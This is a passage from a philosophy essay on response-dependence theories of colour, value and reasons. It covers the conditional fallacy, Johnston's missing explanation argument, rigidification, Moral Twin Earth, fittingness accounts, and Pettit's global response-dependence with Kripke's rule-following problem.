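Rudolf Carnap's early treatment of solubility had the same gap. His rule was that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble. Carnap accepted the gap, but many philosophers did not, and they eventually defined solubility by what the lump *would* do in water, which is the kind of definition Martin refuted.

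Wright can't fill the gap by saying that the watermelon is red inside if an observer would judge it red after somebody cut it open without changing its colour. The phrase "without changing its colour" presupposes that the watermelon has a colour before anyone judges it, which violates the independence condition.

Wright would do better to follow Lewis and hold fixed the physical make-up of the surface, which we can describe without mentioning colour. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013) makes a suggestion inspired by Lewis's analysis but does not discuss it in detail. Holding the surface fixed gives the right answer for both the watermelon and the chameleon. It also gives judgments a smaller role, since they determine which kinds of surface count as red, and the surface then determines the colour of each unseen thing. For colour, this may be all Wright needs. It is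 much less clear what we should hold fixed for an intention that somebody has never thought about.

The paper mainly proposes letting the favourable conditions vary, and it concludes that theories of response-dependence can survive the conditional fallacy. This is attractive for things that light changes. Daylight darkens unexposed photographic paper, so we might deny that daylight is a good condition for judging its colour, and we could choose dim light for rhodopsin. But we then have to say why dim light suits rhodopsin and noon light suits a tomato. If the reason is that noon light would change rhodopsin's colour, we have again presupposed a colour. If the reason is that noon light would change its chemistry, we are relying on something scientists had to discover, so the equation may no longer be knowable a priori.

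### When the judgment makes the difference

Putting the C-conditions first doesn't rule out changes caused by the judgment itself. A chameleon might stay red under bright lights and while observers stare at it, but turn green the moment anyone judges that it is red. The C-conditions hold throughout, but the chameleon is green when an observer judges that it is red, so the provisional biconditional is false.

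It doesn't matter that no such animal exists, because Wright needs people to know the biconditional by reflection, and reflection does not seem to rule the animal out. There are also ordinary examples outside colour. Someone lying awake may notice that she has finally stopped thinking about tomorrow's exam, and noticing this makes her think about the exam again.

One possible reply is that the observer was judging the chameleon's colour a moment earlier, when it was still red. But nobody had judged its colour at that moment, so she seems to have reported a colour it already had. Another reply is to add a C-condition that judging must not change the thing's colour, but that again presupposes facts about colour. Wright could perhaps say that such cases are so strange that our concept of red was never meant to cover them. He would then have to say which cases are too strange, without simply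 listing the ones where the judgment doesn't match the colour.

### Is the conditional to blame?

So many definitions fail in this way that we may wonder whether the fault lies in the "would" itself. Girard and Moretti, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, set out the argument in a general form. Let *p* be the statement we want to analyse ("the chameleon is red"), *q* the statement that the C-conditions hold, and *r* the statement that the response occurs. There are two premises:

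- Necessarily, *p* is true if and only if *r* would be true if *q* were true.
- If *q* were true, *p* would be false.

From these it follows that *p* is false already, which is absurd if the chameleon is red.

To see why it follows, suppose that *p* is true. By the first premise, *r* would be true if *q* were. On the usual account of such conditionals, this means that *r* is true in the situations most like the actual one in which *q* is true. Take one of those situations. By the second premise, *p* is false there. But *q* and *r* are both true there, and in standard logics that is enough to make "if *q* were true, *r* would be true" hold there as well. By the first premise, *p* must then be true there, which is a contradiction. So *p* was false to begin with. (The proof assumes that *q* is possible.)

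The step that infers a conditional from the truth of its two parts depends on strong centring, the assumption that every situation is more like itself than any other situation is like it. Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, suggest that finkish cases expose assumptions like this one and do not provide a general way to refute conditional analyses. They propose looking for a different conditional, which depends on a whole neighbourhood of situations and does not obey all the traditional rules.

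Giving up strong centring would block the general proof but would not obviously save the basic equation. In the chameleon's case we don't need the proof, because we know how the chameleon would look if somebody switched on the light. It would also look green in nearly every similar situation, unless we counted as similar some situations in which chameleons had no such reflex.

Wright used a related argument against a theory of truth associated with Charles Sanders Peirce. On this theory, a statement is true if and only if people would rationally believe it under ideal conditions for inquiry. If conditions were ideal, the statement "Conditions for inquiry are ideal" would be true, and so people would rationally believe it. The theory therefore implies that the statement is true now, although conditions are not ideal. Girard and Moretti reply that arguments of this kind are valid only if we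 make controversial assumptions about how possible situations are related, and that someone who defines truth in terms of belief need not accept those assumptions.

### Would a fully informed person want lessons?

Theories of value that rely on an ideal judge face the problem in a more practical form. They are versions of the approval theory of goodness that Yates discusses. Many of them require the judge to be fully informed, because people often want things only because they lack information. Applied to advice, the theory is that an action is good for someone if she would want to do it were she fully informed.

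Suppose Maria is about to move to Lisbon and speaks no Portuguese. Lessons would be good for her. But a fully informed Maria would already know Portuguese and would not want lessons, so the theory implies that they would not be good for the actual Maria. Full information removes the ignorance that made the lessons worth having, just as the light made the chameleon stop being red.

Definitions of quality can fail in the same way. If a good textbook is one that a fully informed reader would want to read, then no introduction to chemistry is good, because that reader has nothing to learn from it. Similarly, if a funny joke is one that a fully informed judge would laugh at, there may be no funny jokes, because that judge already knows every punchline.

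Wright's solution helps little here. Its provisional version would be that if Maria is fully informed, then lessons are good for her if and only if she wants them. Nobody is fully informed, so this gives no account of what is good for anyone. The gap matters less for colour because Wright requires only normal light and normal eyesight, which are common.

The philosophers Peter Railton and Michael Smith offer a better reply. They ask what the fully informed person would want her actual self to do, or to want, given everything that self lacks. The ideal judge becomes an adviser instead of an example to copy. Smith illustrates the difference with a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. If the actual player walked over, he would probably hit his opponent with the racket, so his rational self would advise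 him to leave the court.

This gives the right answer about Maria. Her informed self knows that the actual Maria speaks no Portuguese, and knows what a year in Lisbon would be like without it, so she would want the actual Maria to take the lessons. The reply works much as Lewis's repair does, by holding fixed the feature that the test would otherwise destroy. It also works for the textbook, since an expert can recommend it to a beginner without wanting to read it herself.

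But why would the informed Maria want what is good for the actual one? If learning everything has changed what she cares about, she may find the actual Maria's plans dull and want her to study Sanskrit instead. If she wants the actual Maria to have lessons because she can see that they are good for her, then her wanting tracks what is good and does not determine it, which is the problem Socrates raised for Euthyphro. Defenders of the reply need the informed Maria to start from the actual Maria's desires and add only information. That is plausible in this case, since Maria wants to find work and talk to her neighbours, and lessons would help with both. But then why the lessons are good for her is mostly explained by her own desires and by facts about how to satisfy them.

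If anyone's response makes a joke funny, it is the response of a listener who doesn't know the punchline. A judge who already knows it can recommend the joke only by predicting that the listener will laugh.

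## Can a thing look red because it is red?

A natural explanation of why tomatoes look red is that they are red. This seems to give a cause, as when we say that a window broke because a stone hit it. Johnston counts the belief that colours explain our experiences among the core beliefs about colour. But from the late 1980s onwards he also argued that being red does not explain looking red if "red" is response-dependent, which philosophers call the missing explanation argument.

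### The argument and its principle

Yates sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Suppose that "red" is response-dependent. Then it is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.
3. Given the equivalence in step 1, we can replace "they are red" in step 2 with "they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions".
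4. We then get the statement that some things are disposed to look red because they are disposed to look red, which explains nothing.
5. So either "red" is not response-dependent or step 2 is false.
6. Step 2 is part of our concept of red, because we think of red as a quality we can see. So "red" is not response-dependent.

The replacement in step 3 needs a principle to justify it. Johnston's principle, with the letters changed, is this:

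*Suppose A and B are equivalent, a priori and necessarily. If "E because A" is a true empirical explanation, then "E because B" is not an explanatory solecism.*

An explanatory solecism is a "because" statement that we can know a priori to be false. For example, "It is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red" is a solecism, since nothing explains itself. Without the principle, the biconditional and the ordinary explanation can both be true.

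The course notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* use a stronger principle, that "E because B" must also be true. This is probably too strong. A machine could sort flat, straight-sided pieces of wood by counting their corners, and light up when a piece has three. It would light up because the piece has three corners, not because it has three sides, although any such piece with three corners has three sides. But "because it has three sides" is not a solecism, since we have to examine the machine to learn that this explanation is false. The example therefore does not refute Johnston's weaker principle.

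The word "empirical" is also important. "It is true that it is raining because it is raining" seems correct, and its two halves are a priori equivalent. Replacing the first half with the second gives "It is raining because it is raining". Johnston can allow this, because nobody finds out by observation that rain makes it true that it is raining.

Socrates used much the same argument against Euthyphro when he swapped "holy" for "dear to the gods". The argument also threatens Wright's account, in which the response is a judgment, even though he puts the C-conditions first. Suppose it is a priori that, when the C-conditions are met, a tomato is red if and only if Ann judges that it is. Then "the C-conditions are met and the tomato is red" is equivalent to "the C-conditions are met and Ann judges the tomato red". Ann judges the tomato red because it is red and she is looking at it attentively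 in good light, as the C-conditions require. Substitution turns this into the claim that she judges it red because she judges it red and is looking at it attentively in good light.

### Valuing things because they are valuable

In the version about value, the biconditional is that a thing is valuable if and only if we are disposed to value it under suitable conditions, such as careful reflection. We also seem to believe that we are disposed to value some things, such as friendship, because they are valuable. If we use the biconditional to replace "valuable" in that belief, we get the empty statement that we are disposed to value friendship because we are disposed to value it.

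Johnston concluded that our ordinary concept of value is not response-dependent, since we use it to explain our responses and a response-dependent concept could not do that. But he did not think we had to keep the concept as it is. Yates reports that he thought some of our concepts should be revised to show that the properties they express are dispositions. With the revised concept of value, we would have to explain why people value friendship by citing its other features, such as company and help in trouble, and human psychology.

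Some concepts need no such revision. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* gives the example of "nauseating". If half the passengers on a ferry feel sick after eating the fish soup, saying that they feel sick because the soup was nauseating does not help the captain, who wants to know whether the cause was bacteria, the smell or the waves. Substitution still produces an empty statement here, but the original was nearly empty too, so little explanation is lost.

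López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, thinks value is more like nausea than Johnston allows. He suggests that perhaps some funny things amuse us because they make us expect a connection between ideas that we know are not connected. We would not normally say that their being funny causes our amusement. Similarly, he says, our disposition to value certain things must have a complicated causal explanation, but their being good is not part of it. If so, we should not expect to explain why we value things by saying that they are good, and Johnston's argument gives no reason to revise the concept.

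Nicholas Sturgeon takes the other side, using an example from Gilbert Harman. Somebody sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks this is wrong. Sturgeon argues that to imagine the act not being wrong, we have to imagine the children doing something else, and then she might well not have thought it wrong. So its wrongness seems to help explain her judgment. López de Sa replies that this argument assumes an act's natural features settle whether it is wrong, whatever anyone's responses are. His own theory of value denies that, so the example cannot be used to refute it.

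People may also find "we value friendship because it is valuable" convincing since "because" can introduce a reason as well as a cause. If it introduces a reason, the sentence means that friendship deserves to be valued, and Johnston's principle does not apply because this is not an empirical explanation. This doesn't entirely rescue the response-dependent theory, since being disposed to value friendship is also a poor reason to value it, and a theory of value should address that.

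Johnston later argued that some feelings are literally perceptions of objective values. Wedgwood (2001) doubts this in *Sensing values?*, because theories that tie value to our feelings may explain Johnston's starting assumptions equally well.

### Two questions about one disposition

Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied to Johnston in 1993. They accept the substitution principle but argue, in Yates's account, that "Why is it disposed to look red?" is ambiguous. The question can be about possession, that is, why the tomato has this disposition rather than another. The answer will then describe whatever underlies the disposition, such as the pigment in the skin. The question can also be about manifestation, that is, why the tomato looks red when somebody looks at it in suitable conditions.

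Menzies and Pettit think that ordinary beliefs about seeing colours require "because it is red" to answer only the question about manifestation. Substituting "disposed to look red" for "red" then gives "The tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red", which is as acceptable as saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. The explanation of the glass isn't very informative, but it does suggest that an ordinary knock was enough. Similarly, the explanation of the tomato indicates that its appearance is not due to a red lamp or a fault in somebody's eyes.

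This works well for explanations of how a thing looks on one occasion. But a child might ask why fire engines always look red to everyone, and "because they are red" still seems a good answer. That seems to explain the standing disposition. Menzies and Pettit could say it is a loose way of mentioning the paint. Johnston argued in 1998 that we can perceive colours only if they explain the disposition itself. Alexander Miller replied in 2001 that a weaker condition, such as the one Menzies and Pettit propose, is enough. Miller's view seems more plausible, since it is hard to see why perceiving a tomato's colour on Tuesday should require the colour to explain more than how the tomato looks that day.

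### Is the substitution principle true?

Miller (1995) had earlier attacked the principle itself in *Objectivity Disfigured*, where he tries to show that Johnston is still some distance from refuting the theories Johnston attacks. Yates takes from Miller the objection that the principle is plausible only if the two sides of the biconditional have the same content. Most defenders of response-dependence claim only that competent speakers can know by reflection that the biconditional is true.

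Yates answers that the biconditional could be a priori only if the concept of red were the concept of a disposition to look red. His answer relies on his general view of how such equations become a priori, which is open to doubt for the reasons given earlier.

However, Johnston's argument about colour doesn't need the whole principle. The explanation at issue is that a thing is disposed to look red because it is red, and the response-dependent theory makes being red equivalent to having that disposition. So Johnston needs only the claim that no empirical explanation links two facts that are equivalent a priori and necessarily. This is easier to believe, because we can usually conceive of a cause without its effect and usually need observation to connect them. Miller's reply would be much stronger with an uncontroversial example of a cause and effect that we could know to be equivalent by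 reflection alone, but it is hard to think of one.

### Johnston's version of 1998

Johnston's later version starts from a requirement that López de Sa calls "receptivity", which says that if we can perceive a property, it must help to cause our general disposition to respond as we do to things that have it. If redness meets this requirement, it could have been present without that effect, because people might have had different eyes or brains. The biconditional connecting redness with our responses is therefore contingent, but Johnston's 1998 definition of response-dependence requires it to be necessary. So no property we can perceive is response-dependent in his sense.

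This version applies to fewer theories than it may seem to. Many philosophers who think colours are dispositions mean dispositions to affect people *as they actually are*. They can say that tomatoes would still have been red if human eyes had been different. Johnston's definition excludes biconditionals that are necessary because of a clause like this. López de Sa points out that this version therefore doesn't apply to most dispositional theories of colour, and that Johnston acknowledged this himself.

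In *Why the New Missing Explanation Argument Fails, Too* (2006), Jussi Haukioja argues that the explanation Johnston says we would lose is not empirical, and only looks empirical because of how Johnston sets up the argument. If this is correct, a response-dependent theory does not have to preserve it as a causal explanation.

The example of rain shows how a statement could mislead us like this. We have to look outside to find out whether it is raining, but not to find out that rain would make "it is raining" true. Similarly, we have to look at a tomato to learn that it is red, but perhaps not to learn that if it is red, it is disposed to look red. One way to test this is to look for a case where the explanation fails. A patient may have a cold and a headache that the cold didn't cause. If redness were an ordinary cause of the disposition to look red, we should be able to conceive of a red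 thing that has this disposition for some unrelated reason. Such cases are difficult to describe, which counts in Haukioja's favour. A philosopher who thinks redness is a physical feature of surfaces will say that the difficulty only shows how reliable this cause is.

### A property that makes things look red

In *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, Bradley (2011) agrees that Johnston's argument defeats response-dependence as philosophers usually formulate it. He proposes a new formulation, modelled on the change from behaviourism to functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Behaviourists identified pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as wincing, whereas functionalists identify it with a state that *causes* such behaviour. Similarly, Bradley replaces "red things are disposed to look red" with "red things have a property that makes them look red".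 Jonathan Cohen defends a theory of this kind, on which red is the property that disposes its bearers to look red.

A tomato that looks red because it is red would then look red because it has a property that makes it look red. The claim is no longer that something explains itself, but it still sounds rather empty. Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, discusses the general form of this worry using a simplified theory on which pain is the property that causes wincing. On that theory, can we explain why somebody winced by saying that he was in pain?

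Bradley thinks we can explain the man's wince by saying he was in pain, because this rules out other explanations. He might have winced because a wizard cast a spell on him, because a scientist who controlled his muscles pressed a button, or because a few nerves fired at random. If he winced because he was in pain, the cause was a state inside him that regularly has this effect. Bradley adds that leaving out detail can even improve an explanation. If a conductor is irritated because Bob coughed, but has nothing against Bob in particular, "someone coughed" explains the irritation better than "Bob coughed".

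He also denies that a connection in meaning prevents a causal connection. "There is sunburn" entails "there is a sun", yet the sun still causes the sunburn. On the simplified theory, we know a priori only that *if* pain exists, it causes wincing. We have to investigate the world to find out whether anything has that effect.

This is the most promising reply for explanations of how things look on particular occasions, but it is less clear that it preserves the explanation of a thing's standing disposition to look red. On Lewis's account, roughly, a thing has a disposition only if some intrinsic property of it would help produce the response. If we can know this by reflection, "it has a property that makes it look red" may again be equivalent to "it is disposed to look red", and Johnston can make his substitution. But that would also count against his principle, because "the glass is disposed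 to break because something in its structure makes it break when struck" is barely informative but doesn't seem absurd.

Pettit's theory avoids the problem in another way, by allowing "red" to name a physical property of surfaces. *Response-Dependence Theories* points out that such a property can cause things to look red in the ordinary way. The same surfaces could have looked different to creatures with other eyes, so the biconditional need not be necessary, though it may still be a priori, and Johnston's principle does not apply.

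### Do dispositions cause anything?

In their reply, Menzies and Pettit assume that a thing can look red because it is disposed to look red. This claim has to be true as well as linguistically acceptable. If seeing a colour means being affected by it, "because" must introduce a cause.

A vase falls from a shelf onto a tiled floor and breaks. *The Material Mind* uses this example and describes it as controversial whether the vase's fragility helped to cause the breaking. In *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson hold that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and is not itself causally active. According to *Colours and Causes* (1997), Jackson and Pargetter's reason is that there is nothing left for the disposition to do. The structure of the glass, together with the impact, already accounts for the breaking.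 In the same way, the tomato's surface already accounts for the red appearance.

Yates mentions another argument, based on David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct existences, with no necessary connection between them. If a thing is disposed to look red and the right circumstances arise, it seems the thing must look red. The disposition would then be necessarily connected to the appearance, so it could not be the cause.

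The connection is looser than this suggests, because a fragile glass can be struck without breaking, like the packed glass in the last section. We could restore the necessity by adding the condition that nothing interferes. Bradley's discussion suggests a more direct response, which is to reject Hume's principle for properties that we define by their effects. He accepts that such properties are necessarily connected to their effects and that this conflicts with the principle, but he does not think the conflict makes the properties objectionable.

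A property can also be relevant to explaining an effect without causing it. *Program explanation* (1990), by Jackson and Pettit, explains that a property can be relevant in this way because its presence ensures that some more basic property is there to cause the effect. Fragility would ensure that the vase had a structure that could shatter, and redness would ensure that the tomato had a surface that could produce red appearances. This kind of relevance seems to be enough for most everyday uses of "it looks red because it is red".

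Yates warns that if dispositions cause nothing, and colours are dispositions, then people project colours onto things rather than detect them. He concludes that the "qualified realism" response-dependence offered would not be realism at all. Pargetter used the same idea to argue that moral properties cannot be both response-dependent and perceptible. A defender could answer that we see a tomato's colour by being affected by its surface, just as we can see that ice is slippery by watching somebody's feet slide. Whether this counts as seeing the colour itself depends on what we expect of perception.

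### The concept of red and redness itself

Johnston's conclusion is about our concepts. If the argument works, nobody can know by reflection alone that being red is necessarily equivalent to being disposed to look red. Yates points out that the property of being red could still be that disposition, just as water is H2O even though reflection alone can't reveal it. *The Aposteriori Response-Dependence of the Colors* (López De Sa 2013) defends a view of this kind, on which colours are dispositions by nature but finding out that a property is response-dependent is largely an empirical matter.

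If redness turned out to be the disposition to look red, it could not also cause things to have that disposition, because nothing causes itself. The belief that fire engines are disposed to look red because they are red would then be false as a causal claim, even though we could not have discovered this by reflecting on the concept of red. We could still believe that a fire engine looks red on a particular occasion because it is red, provided that dispositions can explain their manifestations. But we would still have to either say that redness is something other than the disposition or give up part of what we ordinarily believe about colour, which is the kind of revision Johnston was willing to make.

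## What happens when people's responses change?

Suppose that over a few generations everyone comes to approve of cruelty to animals. If being good is a matter of having people's approval, cruelty will then have become good. Simon Blackburn, whom Yates quotes, thinks instead that such a change would not make cruelty permissible and "just means that everyone has deteriorated". On his view cruelty itself stays the same, unlike the chameleon's colour, which changed when somebody looked at it.

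In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis holds roughly that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He saw the same difficulty for this view. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes Lewis's example that even under ideal conditions, we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze above everything else. It seems wrong to say they would then have been valuable.

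### Adding "actually"

The usual remedy is to rigidify, which means tying the property to the responses people actually have. The word "actually" keeps a description fixed on the real situation even when we imagine a different one. If Ana is the tallest person in a room, Ben could have been the tallest had he grown more. But he could not have been the person who is *actually* the tallest, because that person is Ana.

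The plain and rigidified equations for red below are adapted from Yates. "Tomato sensations" means the kind of visual sensation that ripe tomatoes now give us.

- *Plain:* x is red if and only if, in normal conditions, x is disposed to cause tomato sensations in normal observers.
- *Rigidified:* x is red if and only if, in *actual*, normal conditions, x is disposed to cause tomato sensations in *actual* normal observers.

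Suppose surgeons operate on everyone overnight, so that whatever used to cause tomato sensations now causes grass sensations, and vice versa. According to the plain equation, grass is red the next morning and post boxes are green, although neither has changed. According to the rigidified equation, post boxes are still red but look green. Many philosophers find the second description obviously better. Yates does not share this intuition about colours, and is less sure about moral values.

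The word "actually" handles only imagined changes. If surgeons really do operate on everyone tomorrow, the altered observers will be actual people, so the equation has to mean observers as they actually are *now*. Adding "now" also handles Blackburn's case, since cruelty stays bad because people as they are now disapprove of it, whatever their descendants feel.

It is unclear why present responses should have this authority, since the descendants could rigidify too. Their word "good" would then apply to whatever they approve of, and they could say that we had failed to appreciate cruelty. Lewis himself thought that rigidifying seemed to "hinder the expression of our worry" more than remove it. Koons adds that there may be no single set of present responses to fix on. A committed defender of animal rights and a contented meat-eater might respond differently to the painless killing of animals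 even after both had learned all the facts, because their earlier moral beliefs have shaped their dispositions. Choosing the people with the correct moral beliefs would bring back the problem of Wright's morally suitable judge.

Vallentyne (1995) argues in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* that a rigidified theory of morality is not really response-dependent. Suppose people as they are now disapprove of an action exactly when it fails to maximise happiness. On the rigidified theory, an action in any possible situation is wrong if and only if it fails to maximise happiness, whatever anyone in that situation feels about it. Vallentyne compares this with using "the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers" to pick out H2O. The description mentions us, but H2O would be the same stuff if nobody drank it. In the same way, our disapproval picks out a feature of actions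 that has no necessary connection with disapproval.

As Vallentyne makes clear, this argument assumes that two features are identical if they occur in exactly the same possible cases. A defender of response-dependence could reject this assumption and say that failing to maximise happiness is wrong *because* actual people disapprove of it. But this would be a strange explanation of why cruelty is wrong on a planet where nobody has heard of us.

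### Red, bitter and good

Not every response-dependent property needs rigidifying. López de Sa imagines that people's sense of humour has changed so completely that *The Simpsons* no longer amuses anyone, even when they pay attention. On a rigidified theory, the show would still be funny because it amuses people as they actually are. López de Sa agrees with Gerald Lang that hardly anyone would take this suggestion seriously, and he thinks the same is true of "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable".

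More controversially, he thinks it is also true of "good", although he accepts that many people report the opposite intuition. One of his arguments is about motivation. Tying goodness to our responses is appealing partly because it explains why we would desire good things if we reflected properly and were not weak-willed. A rigidified theory makes this connection a matter of luck, because people whose responses had changed could reflect for as long as they liked and still not desire what was good.

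Peter Railton also argues against rigidifying "good", because he thinks it behaves more like "bitter" than like "red". "Red" is fixed by our actual responses, whereas "bitter" is relative to a population. If everyone's tongue changed and honey began to taste bitter, we would probably say that honey had become bitter to us, not that it was still sweet but nobody could taste the sweetness.

His example, which Yates simplifies, is set in a future where humans reproduce by cloning and no longer attach moral importance to biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, but they grew up apart and neither knows that they are related. One day they share a taxi with a third man, Bill, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill than to Ethan. People today may feel some moral approval at the thought of Ed talking to his relative. If "good" is rigidified on our responses, it is therefore better for Ed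 to talk to Ethan, and people in the future have become insensitive to the value of kinship. Railton expects us to agree that, from Ed's point of view, it would be better to talk to Bill. He therefore relativises goodness:

*x is good for population P if and only if, in normal conditions, x is disposed to cause moral approval in normal members of P.*

This is plausible for Ed, who is most affected by the conversation. But it also implies that cruelty to animals is good for any population whose normal members approve of it, which is what Blackburn objected to. Railton's equation treats the two cases alike, even though the animals are the ones who suffer from the cruelty and their responses do not count.

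### Moral Twin Earth

Sean Holland argues that neither version works, using a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons first directed against other theories. In the experiment, people on Earth judge actions good only if somebody does them out of duty. People on Twin Earth, a planet otherwise much like ours, judge actions good only if they have good consequences. A man pays for a new hospital wing purely to impress his neighbours, and the wing saves many lives. Twin-Earthlings call his action good, and Earthlings deny that it is.

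If each community's word is rigidified on its own responses, "good" stands for one property on Earth and another on Twin Earth. Both communities are then right, and they disagree no more than two people on the phone when one says "It's raining here" and the other says "It isn't raining here". Yet they seem to disagree just as philosophers on Earth do when they argue about duty and consequences. Holland also finds it unacceptable that cruelty could be good for a population that approved of it, so he rejects Railton's version too. He concludes that value is not a disposition to produce responses.

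Mark LeBar replies with a dilemma. If the two planets differ morally, they must also differ in some non-moral way, and the relevant difference here is in people's temperaments. If this difference doesn't justify the Twin-Earthlings in judging as they do, their judgments have no rational justification, and we need not worry that they differ from ours. If it does, people with another temperament can have good reasons to approve of other things, and it would be chauvinistic to insist that only our responses determine what is good. LeBar suspects that our intuitions about Twin Earth mislead us, because they come from our own responses and we are applying them to people who respond differently.

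LeBar's second option gives a reason not to rigidify, but it does not explain why the two communities seem to contradict each other. His first option relies on a distinction between justified and unjustified responses, which a theory cannot explain if it only describes the responses people are disposed to have.

Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that Holland's objection works against theories that tie moral value directly to responses, but not against response-dependent accounts of more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, on which a moral theory could be built. Such an account might explain why cruelty would still harm animals even if people came to enjoy watching it, since harm to an animal could depend on the animal's own responses, such as pain and fear. We would still need to explain separately why causing harm is wrong.

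### Meriting the response

The main alternative, a *fittingness* account, appeals to the responses a thing merits rather than the responses people would have. On this account, a joke is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it, and a person is admirable if she merits admiration. Many English words, such as "blameworthy" and "praiseworthy", suggest this structure. *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* argues that philosophers should take the form of such words seriously and not identify blameworthiness with whatever makes a person worthy of blame.

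These accounts deal easily with changes in response. Koons points out that slavery always merited outrage, even if most people were once incapable of feeling it. Likewise, cruelty would not merit approval just because people came to approve of it. We need not give present responses special authority, so we can also say that some of our own are mistaken.

King argues in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* that it would be surprising if a great many normal people in normal conditions were wrong about which things are red or bitter, but much less surprising if they were wrong about which dishes are well balanced or which paintings are beautiful. King also imagines an artwork that people are disposed to appreciate because it flatters them. On a dispositional theory, the flattery seems to count in the work's favour, but a fittingness theorist can reply that flattery does not make appreciation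 fitting.

An ideal judge can play the same role. David Hume appealed to critics with delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. King treats a theory like this as a fittingness account if qualities such as good sense are evaluative. If the theory specifies the judge in purely descriptive terms, it is still a dispositional account.

The drawback is that a fittingness account explains beauty in terms of another evaluative notion. King says such accounts "only push the normativity around". If we reduce fittingness to psychological facts, we return to a dispositional theory and its problems. If we don't, we have to accept facts about what merits appreciation that don't consist in anyone's dispositions to appreciate things. Many people found response-dependence attractive because it seemed to avoid such facts.

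Socrates's question also arises here. Is appreciation fitting because the painting is beautiful, or is the painting beautiful because appreciation is fitting? King thinks the first answer seems right, but a fittingness theory requires the second. Defenders sometimes reply that the painting's more basic features, such as its composition, explain both facts. That is reasonable, but if the composition makes the painting beautiful independently of anyone's response, it isn't clear what the response contributes.

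Defenders also have to say which reasons for a response count. If a tyrant threatens to hurt anyone who doesn't admire him, people have a reason to admire him, but this doesn't make him admirable. The obvious way to exclude the threat is to say that it has no bearing on whether he is admirable, but then the theory relies on the notion it was supposed to explain.

King argues that insightful art makes this harder. A novel might give a reader an insight into her own marriage, which seems a good reason to appreciate the novel. But the insight is a benefit to the reader, as escaping the tyrant's threat would be. It is also about her marriage, not the novel, whereas amusement is directed at the joke that causes it. King suggests that response-dependence may suit some aesthetic properties, such as sublimity, without explaining all aesthetic value.

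### Reasons and rational responses

A recent exchange about reasons for action raises the same problem. Marko Jurjako argued in a 2024 book that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact, in conditions where she is rational. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako 2026) illustrates the need for such conditions with Bernard Williams's example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and so wants to drink what is in her glass, but has no reason to because the glass, unknown to her, contains petrol.

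David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks responses create reasons should consult improved responses instead of actual ones. It makes sense to improve a thermometer because the temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer's reading. Jurjako answers that we need improved responses so that people can be wrong about their reasons, just as they can be wrong about colours in bad light.

Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, is sympathetic to Jurjako's view but thinks he has not shown it is better than its rivals. Someone may have a reason to phone his mother when she is expecting a call, and none when she is taking a nap. Philosophers who think reasons are independent of our responses can accept this by saying that the reason depends on the circumstances. Jurjako replies that the son has this reason, and other people don't, because he cares about his mother. If she had always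 treated him badly, he might have a reason not to call. But that example changes their history as well as his feelings, so an opponent could say that the history makes the difference.

Sun also doubts that the concept of a moral reason would be worth keeping if we revised it in this way. People seem to use it for things that matter regardless of what anyone cares about. Jurjako suspects that moral practice would survive the discovery that nothing matters regardless of what people care about, because moral rules help people live together.

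Jurjako's view depends heavily on what "rational" means. His notion of rationality is partly normative but thin, since in its most basic form being rational is close to pursuing one's aims effectively. He does not assume that all rational people would agree. It seems to follow that rational people who had lost all sympathy for animals might have no reason to spare them, so Blackburn's objection would apply again. Jurjako could avoid this by requiring rational people to care about suffering, but then he would be using a moral standard to decide which responses count.

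## Do all our concepts depend on human responses?

Philip Pettit argues for global response-dependence, the thesis that every concept, including "square", depends on human responses just as "red" does. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* explains it, people learn basic concepts from examples and define all the others, directly or indirectly, in terms of the basic ones. A child learns "red" from red things that somebody points out, but may learn "bachelor" from a definition. If every basic concept depends on responses, the rest do so indirectly.

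This seems to threaten Wright's test, which was supposed to distinguish red from square. But Pettit starts from a different problem, which is how anyone manages to follow a rule.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose a woman has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

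Her past answers fit both functions, so they can't show which one she meant. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of stones together, but the sceptic can ask how she knows that "count" didn't mean something equally odd for large heaps. Saying that she was always disposed to answer 125 doesn't help much, because she is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and those mistakes aren't part of what she means by "plus".

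Words learned from samples raise the same difficulty. A father teaching his daughter "square" points to a floor tile, a cracker and a window pane. All three are square, but they also share the property of being either square and on Earth or round and on the Moon. What makes "square" mean the first property rather than the second?

### From examples to a rule

Pettit's answer begins with the learner. After a few samples, the girl finds some new things similar to them and others not, without surveying the properties that the samples share and choosing one. Yates describes this as a primitive disposition to react, for instance by having a certain sensation. The girl will point to a square on a chessboard and ignore an orange, and she has no inclination to point to round things on the Moon. The samples fit endlessly many rules, but they suggest only one to somebody who reacts as she does.

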